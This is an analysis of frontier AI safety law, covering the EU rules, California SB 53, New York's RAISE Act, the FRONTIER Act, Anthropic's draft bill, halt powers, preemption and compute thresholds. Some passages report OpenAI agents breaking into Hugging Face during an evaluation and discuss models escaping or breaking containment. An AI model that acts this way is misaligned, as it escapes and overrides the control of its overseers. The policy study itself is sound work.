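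To qualify for the EU's open-source exemption, a model's licence must let people use, modify and redistribute it, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it restricts companies above a certain number of users. The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B would fail on both grounds, because it is above the EU's compute threshold and Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence.

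California and New York have no such exemption. Both define deploying a model as making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. A frontier developer must therefore issue the same report whether it publishes the weights or offers the model through a website. The FRONTIER Act would probably also require a second report from a developer that first offers a model through its website and later publishes the weights.

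### Whether open release should bring heavier duties

Developers of open models object most strongly to being responsible for changes they cannot see. *Out of Control* raises this problem with SB 53, which requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of an existing model but doesn't specify whose modifications count. The person who modified the model may be anonymous or refuse to cooperate. The post proposes adding a sentence to clarify that changes by unaffiliated third parties create no new duties for the original developer.

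That sentence would do no harm, but the danger is smaller than the post suggests. The duty to report arises when a developer deploys the modified version, and a developer does not deploy a copy that a stranger has modified. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* also notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what happens downstream. A victim could still sue the developer for negligence, but the developer could argue that whoever modified the model was to blame, and New York's Act expressly preserves that argument for large developers. A draft of SB 1047 on LegiPlex addressed the same concern by requiring incident reports only for derivatives in the developer's "custody, control, or possession".

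Supporters of open release also point out that outside researchers can study the model directly, a hospital can run it without sending patient records to another company, and small firms need not depend on one laboratory's prices. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that regulators should look at *marginal risk*, the harm people could do with an open model beyond what they could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found too little research to establish that risk for most kinds of misuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded the same year that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Both judgments concerned the models of 2024, so they are weaker evidence about the risks of a model that can find serious flaws in every major operating system.

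The argument for placing heavier duties on developers who release model weights openly is that they cannot take the release back. Suppose a model has a flaw that gives criminals a 0.1% chance each month of causing a $2 billion loss, or $2 million of expected harm a month. The expected harm is $4 million if the developer runs the model itself and blocks the misuse after two months, but about $48 million if people keep using open copies for two years. A test that finds the flaw before release therefore prevents twelve times as much expected harm when the weights will be public.

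Those who favour heavier duties can also point to an odd difference in how the FRONTIER Act treats stolen and published weights. If a thief copies a frontier model's weights, that is a "critical safety incident", even if nobody is hurt. If the developer releases the same weights to everyone, that is a deployment, and the developer owes a report. Supporters of open release can reply that a thief is more likely than an ordinary user to mean harm, and that publication also helps people defend against attacks. But publication also gives the weights to anyone who would have stolen them.

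The open developers' argument is persuasive against duties to track or control a model after release, since nobody can comply with them. But it makes testing before release more important. Someone will probably remove the model's safeguards, so a developer planning to publish weights should test what the model can do without them.

Mondaq describes a version of New York's law that would have required developers to explain how they test for risks from modifying a model or using it to create another. The final Act's list of subjects for a safety framework omits this. A large developer in New York must still assess foreseeable catastrophic risks from deploying its model, and it is easy to foresee that someone will remove the safeguards. But the Act does not expressly require the developer to test a modified copy.

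## Deciding what covered developers must do

A law can cover the right developers and still require too much of them, or require nothing that makes their models safer. In California, SB 1047 would have placed heavy duties on much the same companies that SB 53 covers with lighter ones. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, and both used the same compute threshold. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

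### What California dropped

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the main provisions of SB 1047 that legislators left out of its successor:

- Developers would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a means of shutdown in place before they began training a model.
- The shutdown had to be complete. Critics called this "kill switch" technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development.
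- Independent assessors would have audited each developer every year.
- Developers would have had seventy-two hours to report a safety incident, where SB 53 gives them fifteen days.
- Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

SB 53's maximum penalties are much smaller than those proposed in SB 1047. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $330 million, so SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of $33 million for a first violation and $99 million for the next. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that amount about every 26 minutes.

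The safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection remained. The forum is mostly right to describe SB 53's duties as focused on the deployment stage, but large developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so the law covers some models that the public never sees.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He objected mainly to how the bill chose which systems to regulate. It did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, so it would have applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system while missing small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.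 He also wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

SB 53 does little about those objections to scope, but its duties are lighter, so covering the wrong developer does less harm. The developer of a harmless model has to publish some documents but doesn't have to build a shutdown system before training starts. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described the bill as a "very light-touch" one that relies on transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. Published frameworks and incident reports should also supply some of the evidence that Newsom found lacking.

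Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 1047, wrote in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's "safeguards and policies" mostly came down to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Those requirements became law a year later, but without the provisions that would have let outsiders check on a developer or made a breach expensive. Several of those provisions have since returned elsewhere. New York adopted the seventy-two-hour deadline, Illinois made outside audits compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act would let the federal government halt a model.

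### The duties side by side

In the table, "all" means every frontier developer and "large" means those that also meet the law's financial test. The European rules have a single tier. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, shown here as introduced in July 2026. The table only outlines the Illinois Act, so companies that have to comply will need to check the Act itself for the details marked with a dash.

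| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU systemic-risk rules and Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Large | Large | Required | Framework goes to the Commission; public summary where needed | Large and very large |
| Report on release of a model | All; large developers add risk assessments | All; large developers add risk assessments | Transparency duties | Model report to the Commission; public summary where needed | All, including risk assessments |
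| Serious incidents | All: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | All: 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Report required | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | All must report |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Required | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | Large: yearly audit. Very large: also an IVO |
| Power to halt a model | None | None specific; a court can order a developer to stop breaking the Act | — | Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | Commerce Secretary, over all |
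| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation (large only) | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | — | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying a halt order |

The columns for California and New York are nearly identical because Governor Hochul's amendments copied much of SB 53. Gluck finds that both laws require a framework to describe the same ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous abilities, its security for unreleased weights, and its use of third parties to assess risks. Neither law requires any particular test. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though California requires it to keep the unredacted versions for five years.

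The EU's AI Act goes further on testing. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it to find weaknesses, and to assess and mitigate the risks. Most of the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies must show compliance another way.

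The incident deadlines in the table come from the Code. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It must also bring in independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception was probably unavoidable while so few people are qualified, but a company that doesn't want outside evaluators might not search very hard.

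Two differences between the American state laws are more important than they appear in the table. California protects whistleblowers, while New York's Act doesn't mention them. California requires developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and large developers must send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state every two years, naming their main owners and three points of contact, and to share the cost of running the programme. The penalty for operating without a current statement is only $1,000 a day, or about $365,000 a year.

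### Why the duties rise with size

Audits, like legal advice, are a heavier burden for a small company. An audit costing $2 million a year would take 0.01% of the established laboratory's revenue in the earlier comparison and more than 3% of the young firm's. The larger company also usually has more users, and more staff who could write the documents without stopping other work.

A small developer's model isn't safer just because the developer has less money. A thief who steals its weights can do just as much with them as with a rich firm's. So legislators should excuse small developers from expensive duties but keep the cheap, urgent ones. Being honest about catastrophic risk costs nothing, and reporting an incident might take two employees a few days.

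The laws mostly follow this pattern. In California, a frontier developer below the top tier has only the basic duties. The FRONTIER Act requires more of its middle tier. These developers must publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo an annual compliance audit, but they do not have to hire an IVO. The audit is more limited than an IVO's assessment. An auditor checks whether the developer complied, while an IVO assesses whether its precautions are adequate, which matters because a developer can comply fully with a weak framework.

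Duties can also spread to companies the law doesn't cover. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* expects transparency reports and risk assessments to become normal when companies buy software, raise money or acquire each other, so start-ups may find it worthwhile to produce them. If a hospital won't buy a scheduling program without a catastrophic-risk assessment, the seller has to provide one to make the sale, even though the law doesn't require it. This burden is milder than a legal duty, since a sensible customer will drop a pointless demand.

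### Whether disclosure is enough

Supporters of SB 53's approach think it is too soon to write detailed safety rules. AEI prefers to start with transparency because prescriptive rules can't keep up with the technology. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that narrow duties leave room for experiment and give the state data on risks as they emerge. A badly chosen test could do more harm than a badly chosen disclosure duty, which wastes some staff time. The test could delay a harmless product or, worse, certify a dangerous one, and companies might keep running it for years because the law required it. Brookings adds that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claim to do, which evens out competition between careful and careless firms.

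Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law, because it lacks four things.

The state would have no systematic way to verify that companies keep their promises. It would have to rely on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's own suspicions, so the group expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases. The group quotes Bommasani and colleagues' conclusion that "transparency alone is insufficient", which they illustrated with tobacco companies that distorted public understanding of smoking despite the available evidence.

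The law also sets no minimum for the commitments in a developer's framework. It cannot easily adapt to new technology. California can fix that by passing another bill, but the same weakness in a federal statute could last for years. The law also has no emergency response. If a developer finds a serious catastrophic risk in a model that people are already using, SB 53 does not itself require the developer to reduce that risk, only to follow its own framework.

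The complaint about verification is the hardest to answer. Suppose a developer saves $5 million by skipping a round of testing it promised in its framework, and the state has a one-in-five chance of finding out. With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty is $200,000. If audits raised the chance of detection to four in five, the expected penalty would be $800,000, still far less than the developer saved. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties, a breach lasting thirty days could cost $30 million, making the expected penalty $6 million even at a one-in-five chance of detection. Bad publicity and lost customers would add to the developer's expected losses in every case, but these figures suggest that audits may not change much if penalties are low, and that a state without audits would need very large penalties to deter breaches.

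Audits also can't make up for vague promises, so verification isn't much use without minimum standards. Supporters of transparency-first laws think governments can't yet write those standards well. The FRONTIER Act relies on the government being able to, and gives a Commerce Department official 180 days to write the first minimum requirements.

Americans for Responsible Innovation presented New York's RAISE Act as a better model because it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models with unreasonable risks. The amendments have since removed that ban. Newsom seemed to accept part of the criticism of his own law, SB 53. The group quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

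Other proposals go well beyond the FRONTIER Act. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a House bill, H.R. 10538, which Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026, and a counterpart from Senator Bernie Sanders. The House bill would pause development, including training and fine-tuning, of models trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The pause has no fixed end because nobody knows how long it would take to staff the department. Some reckless breaches could bring up to twenty years in prison. Neither bill has got past referral to a committee, and the Trump administration has ruled out even mandatory licensing before release.

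On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an outline that falls between these positions. As Common Dreams reports, he proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, evaluators inside each company with employee-level access, and a possible wait of sixty to ninety days before anyone uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Safety experts told the outlet that this would not stop the most dangerous advances. SB 1047 also placed duties on developers before training, and those were among the first provisions California dropped.

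### The power to halt a model

An emergency power matters when disclosure and audits have failed, or when they have revealed something alarming. Under the FRONTIER Act, as summarized by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use after making a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to allow it. The provisional order would last forty-five days. A final order would require a written finding and last ninety days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

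The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal district court in Washington. Congress receives a copy of every order. These protections are substantial, but the model stays off during the hearing and any court case.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 reverses that sequence. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, CNA reports. The judge could grant the request only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to tell the department about such a risk within seventy-two hours of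 completing their assessment.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk uses almost the same harm figures as Anthropic's draft, but it covers more kinds of incident, including chemical and nuclear weapons. The larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets an official act first and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft lets the model keep running until the government persuades a judge.

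Shakeel Hashim, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), collects the objections of safety advocates. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, who would probably know far more about AI. The judge would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complains that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running. The judge would almost certainly consider that harm anyway, because it would be the reason for the petition, but an instruction that mentions only one side could still influence a close case.

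How much this matters depends on how sure the government has to be. Suppose officials suspect that a model is dangerous. If they are right, each day it stays available brings a 2% chance of a $2 billion loss, or $40 million in expected harm. Whether or not they are right, switching it off costs its users and developer $10 million a day. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, a halt is worthwhile when

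p × $40 million > $10 million

which is when p exceeds 25%. A judge who wanted proof that the danger was more likely than not would leave the model running whenever the probability was between 25% and 50%, and the public would be worse off. If the possible loss were $20 billion, a halt would be worthwhile at anything above 2.5%.

This reasoning favours a low bar for short halts and is close to Mowshowitz's view. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue later. He points out in thezvi that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, unlike most of the workplace and chemical hazards Anthropic used as a comparison.

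But the example assumes that officials estimate p honestly. An official who wanted to punish a company could cost it $450 million in forty-five days by claiming that its model was dangerous. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. Mowshowitz also thought the June suspension was badly handled, but he concluded that the country needs a formal procedure with a quick route to court, which is roughly what the FRONTIER Act offers.

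Critics also object to the draft's treatment of evaluators. Evaluators would have to register with the department but could certify their own competence without meeting any federal standard, and the department could never write standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. He thought the proposal weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but still called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done. Hashim considers its provisions on company security, failures of containment and the automation of AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

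Anthropic's Anthony Cimino, whose reply Mowshowitz reproduces, defended a court's role by arguing that halting a model is a substantial power that needs guarding against abuse. He conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also promised work on "evaluator shopping", or hiring whichever evaluator is easiest to please. He wrote that the draft did not replace the government's other national security powers. That is hard to reconcile with CNA's and Baker Botts' accounts, in which the draft bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which makes its emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Both bills would therefore remove some of the improvised power that the government used in June.

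Mowshowitz also objected that the thresholds would have made the draft useless in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. He is right that a court could not have halted the model because of that damage alone, though it might have found an imminent risk of something worse. But he seems to be wrong about reporting. According to Cimino's reply, the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, regardless of how much harm results.

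### Answering to several governments at once

Most frontier developers will have to comply with several of these laws. They can meet every reporting deadline by meeting the shortest one, though the reports go to different offices. If a company discovers an incident on Monday morning, it can report to New York by Thursday and give California the same facts that day, well within California's fifteen-day limit. A cautious company will use New York's "reasonable belief" test as the starting point everywhere.

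Differences in definitions cause more trouble. Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights but hasn't yet used them. California and New York count unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so neither would require a report on that ground. The EU's Code would require one within five days, and the FRONTIER Act would also require one. The company can still comply with all these rules by reporting the theft everywhere. But the two states most likely to have the company's headquarters and customers could be the last to receive a formal warning, even though a warning would be most useful before the weights are used.

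None of these laws requires something that another forbids, so for now the cost of complying with several is mostly duplicated paperwork. If the first state's documents cost a developer $2 million and adapting them for each further state cost $200,000, identical laws in all fifty states would add $9.8 million. That is 0.05% of the established laboratory's revenue and 16% of the young firm's, although revenue thresholds like California's would exempt the young firm from most of the work.

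The better argument for a single national law is that a large state could decide which models people everywhere are allowed to use, including people who can't vote there. It could do this by requiring official approval before release, or a test that doesn't work, because a company can't easily release one model in Ohio and a different one in California. So far no state has enacted such a requirement for frontier models.

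### What Congress would override

Only Congress, or an agency to which Congress has given the power, can override a state law outright. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws it called "onerous". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission can cancel state laws on their own, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

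Political pressure has had more effect than lawsuits on at least one frontier bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes HB 286, a Utah bill by Representative Doug Fiefia. The bill used the same compute threshold as California's and a $500 million threshold for its heaviest duties. It passed a House committee without dissent, but the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

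The June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would impose duties on frontier developers and limit state laws for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. In reply, 203 legislators from forty-two states warned that technology companies would use such a clause to get state measures struck down in court. Sacha Haworth, of the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft replaces minimum standards set by states with a federal maximum.

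The FRONTIER Act's clause was narrower, barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, which should include negligence, as well as rules for companies that deploy AI and laws protecting children. Trahan's office gave SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause was meant to block. Whether it would block them is uncertain, because California could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not "new."

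Anthropic's draft would override much the same laws, with much the same exceptions, and would leave state whistleblower laws in place. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is today. Cimino replied that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

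A narrow clause of this kind would do little about the inconsistency that companies complain about most. CCIA, the technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Nearly all of those laws concern something other than catastrophic risk from frontier models, so the FRONTIER Act would leave them in place. Congress would remove three similar frontier statutes, but it would also block any stronger ones that states might pass later. That could be worthwhile if the federal law were stronger and an agency could keep it current, but Anthropic's October draft gave the department no power to set standards for evaluators or for a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, told Hashim that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time".

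Since the November elections, the federal proposals have left more room for state law. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November Trahan published a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Also on 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced a rival House plan.

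At the December panel that Keith covered, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said Congress should match the strongest state protections. Courts could then resolve direct conflicts under the ordinary rule that federal law prevails when a company can't obey both federal and state law. A federal floor would disappoint an industry that wants one set of rules, because any state could still add stricter requirements.

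A federal floor also requires someone to decide which state laws are "more protective". If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were five days, New York's seventy-two-hour deadline would survive and California's fifteen-day deadline would not. The comparison would be harder if a state had stronger whistleblower protections than the federal law but weaker audit requirements. A court that compared the laws as a whole might keep all of the state's law or none of it. If it compared them clause by clause, only the whistleblower rules would survive, and developers would have to follow the strictest clause on each subject, which might come from a different state for each one.

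## Keeping thresholds right as the technology changes

The compute threshold for who must comply will go out of date, whether Congress writes one rule for the whole country or sets a minimum standard that states can exceed. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all use 10^26 operations. Developers spend more on training each year, so more of their models exceed that threshold. They also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so the models below it become more capable.

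### More models above the threshold

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. Most of the growth comes from bigger budgets. In the median case of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), spending on hardware for the largest training run triples each year, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, and training runs get about 13% longer. Together, these changes increase the compute used in the largest run about 4.4 times a year. At fivefold growth, a company whose largest model took 10^25 operations to train will pass 10^26 in about seventeen months.

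Cheaper computing also brings companies over the threshold even if they never raise their budgets, though more slowly. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs $330 million. If computing improves 1.3-fold each year, the same run would cost about $89 million after five years.

This has already happened with a lower threshold. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* found two models trained with more than 10^23 operations in 2020, but more than 40 released in 2023. By May 2025 the total was at least 324. A law that used 10^23 to identify the leading models of 2020 would have covered hundreds of ordinary models within five years.

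Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that about 10 models would be above the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if it booms. Even if the threshold were raised tenfold, to 10^27, the median forecast has more than 100 models above it by 2030.

These figures cover only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many users, and all versions built on one training run count as a single model. The figures are also a poor guide to how many companies the laws will cover, because the 235 models could come mostly from a few laboratories or from a hundred companies producing two or three each.

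The forecast is hard to check against what has happened. An Epoch AI list ending in about mid-2025 includes only two models estimated to be above 10^26, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. Fivefold annual growth would have taken the record past 3 × 10^27 by then.

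Growth may have slowed, or the companies may have stopped revealing enough for outsiders to estimate it. Some evidence points to a slowdown. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that pre-training a model with 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Reinforcement learning offered cheaper improvements, and Josh You expected no new pre-training run of that size until 2027. Growth may therefore be behind the forecast, but even the forecast's scenario of stalled investment has dozens of models above 10^26 operations by 2030.

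### The same ability for less compute

If developers' methods become g times more efficient each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take

C ÷ g^t

after t years. Estimates of g vary widely. The work behind *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put it at a little under 3. A later analysis by Epoch AI, based on its index of model capabilities, put it at about 6. In February 2026 Anson Ho gave a personal best guess of 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest of these estimates, about 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for a halt to the development of more advanced AI.

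| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years for what takes 10^26 today | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The estimates differ so much partly because the data are poor. One method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them, but often there are only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. It calls the method quite unreliable.

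The other method fits a statistical model to many AI models at once, which requires assumptions about how compute, ability and time are related. Ho admits that one of his papers wrongly assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given moment. Parker Whitfill, a critic, argued that correcting this might show the true rate to be as much as nine times slower. None of the published estimates fully captures gains from later-stage training.

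Ho puts an 80% probability on the compute needed for a given ability falling by a factor of between 2 and 50 each year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today could take anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^22 in two years. A legislature can therefore be fairly confident that its threshold will become outdated, but not that a schedule of automatic cuts written into the law would be the right size.

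*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a slower rate of progress, about 2.1 times a year, and attributes 88% of the gain (measured on a logarithmic scale) to changes that help more when a developer uses more compute. In one experiment, replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, small developers gain less from new methods than the leading laboratories do, and dangerous abilities will reach small training runs more slowly than the headline rates suggest.

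That would be good news for compute thresholds, but the evidence is limited. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the conclusions about large models extrapolate the results by five powers of ten. Ho thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, and small companies can use better data too. He gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's abilities with about 3% of the compute.

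*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model if efficiency keeps improving, and no compute threshold would then be workable. By a rough calculation, one A100 chip running for a year at 40% of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10^21 operations, or about 1/25,000 of California's threshold. Efficiency gains would close that gap in about nine years if efficiency tripled every year, or about four and a half if it grew tenfold. Both estimates assume that the gains continue for that long and work just as well on small training runs, which is doubtful.

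### Following the leaders or following the danger

Suppose a legislature set a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2026 because the leading models used that much training compute and models became dangerous at that point. If the leading models' compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach 2.5 × 10^27 operations by 2028. The same dangerous ability would need only 1.1 × 10^25 operations if efficiency improved threefold a year, or 2.8 × 10^24 if it improved sixfold. A threshold for the leading models would then be 225 or 900 times higher than one for dangerous ability, so whoever updates the number has to decide which purpose it serves.

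One argument for a rising threshold is that it keeps the regulator's workload manageable. Epoch AI's median forecast is that 11 notable models released in 2030 will be within a factor of ten of the largest training run. A small government office could examine 11 models a year properly, but it could hardly do the same for every new model above 10^26. If it had to check the paperwork for all of them, it might miss the model that most needed scrutiny.

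New dangers should appear first in the leading models, which gives everyone else some warning and defenders time to adapt. If software companies use a 2026 model to find and fix flaws in their products, a 2028 model with the same skill will find less to exploit. The level of ability that counts as dangerous may therefore rise over time, and a fixed threshold would then burden developers whose models had become fairly harmless.

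The argument for keeping the threshold where it is, or lowering it, is that a model's abilities don't become safer when someone builds a better model. A model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when it would be much cheaper to train. If methods improved threefold a year and chips 1.3-fold, the $330 million training run would cost about $22 million after two years. If methods improved sixfold a year instead, it would cost about $5 million. A rising threshold would release developers from the law just as many more of them became able to build such a model.

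Defenders can adapt to some dangers much faster than to others. A company can patch a software flaw in days, though its customers may take months to install the patch. Stockpiling a vaccine against a new disease takes far longer. The case for letting the threshold rise is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, but a single compute threshold has to cover both.

A threshold tied directly to the largest training run would have its own problems. If a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one, and five companies had models at 5 × 10^26, a sixth company training one with 6 × 10^27 would raise the threshold to 6 × 10^26. The other five would then no longer be covered, although their models hadn't changed. Developers would also struggle to tell whether they were covered, because their rivals keep their training compute secret.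 A regulator with access to their records could at least solve the second problem by publishing a new figure each year.

The harm done by an old threshold also depends on the rest of the law. California's revenue test exempts a start-up from the heavier duties if it crosses 10^26 because chips got cheaper, so leaving the threshold alone does small companies little harm. The EU has no such test for a small firm that crosses 10^25, so the case for raising the threshold is stronger there. Raising it would also be less risky in the EU, because the Commission could still designate a dangerous model that fell below the new threshold.

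A legislature could also use two compute thresholds. A fixed, fairly low one would trigger inexpensive duties such as incident reports, and one that rose with the compute used to train the leading models would trigger audits. This would keep some oversight of models that are no longer among the leaders but may still be dangerous, without requiring audits of every company that could afford a 2026-sized training run.

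### Who may change the number

The laws differ in who can make these changes and in which direction.

| Law | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down |
| New York RAISE Act | The legislature; a state office can make rules, but perhaps not about this | Up or down |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Up or down |
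| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | An Under Secretary of Commerce; only Congress could go below 10^26 | Up only for the Under Secretary |

A draft of California's SB 1047 on Legiplex would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, another California bill, originally gave the attorney general a similar power, but legislators removed it to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

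Instead, the Department of Technology makes recommendations each year. The statute, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, tells it to consider five things:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, matching a federal definition where that is consistent with the Act's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
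- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them
- how simple it is to decide who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The last three criteria favour another simple numerical threshold. A threshold based on a test of a model's abilities would do badly on early notice, and one set as a fixed share of the largest training run would do badly on all three as long as companies keep their compute secret.

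The statute also tends to favour a threshold that tracks the most advanced models. The department must advise on how to keep the term "frontier model" applied to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which describes how advanced a model is relative to others rather than how dangerous it is. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, interprets the yearly review as a guard against "scope creep" as more models cross the threshold. The department could still recommend a lower threshold, because it must also consider the Act's purposes, which include managing catastrophic risk.

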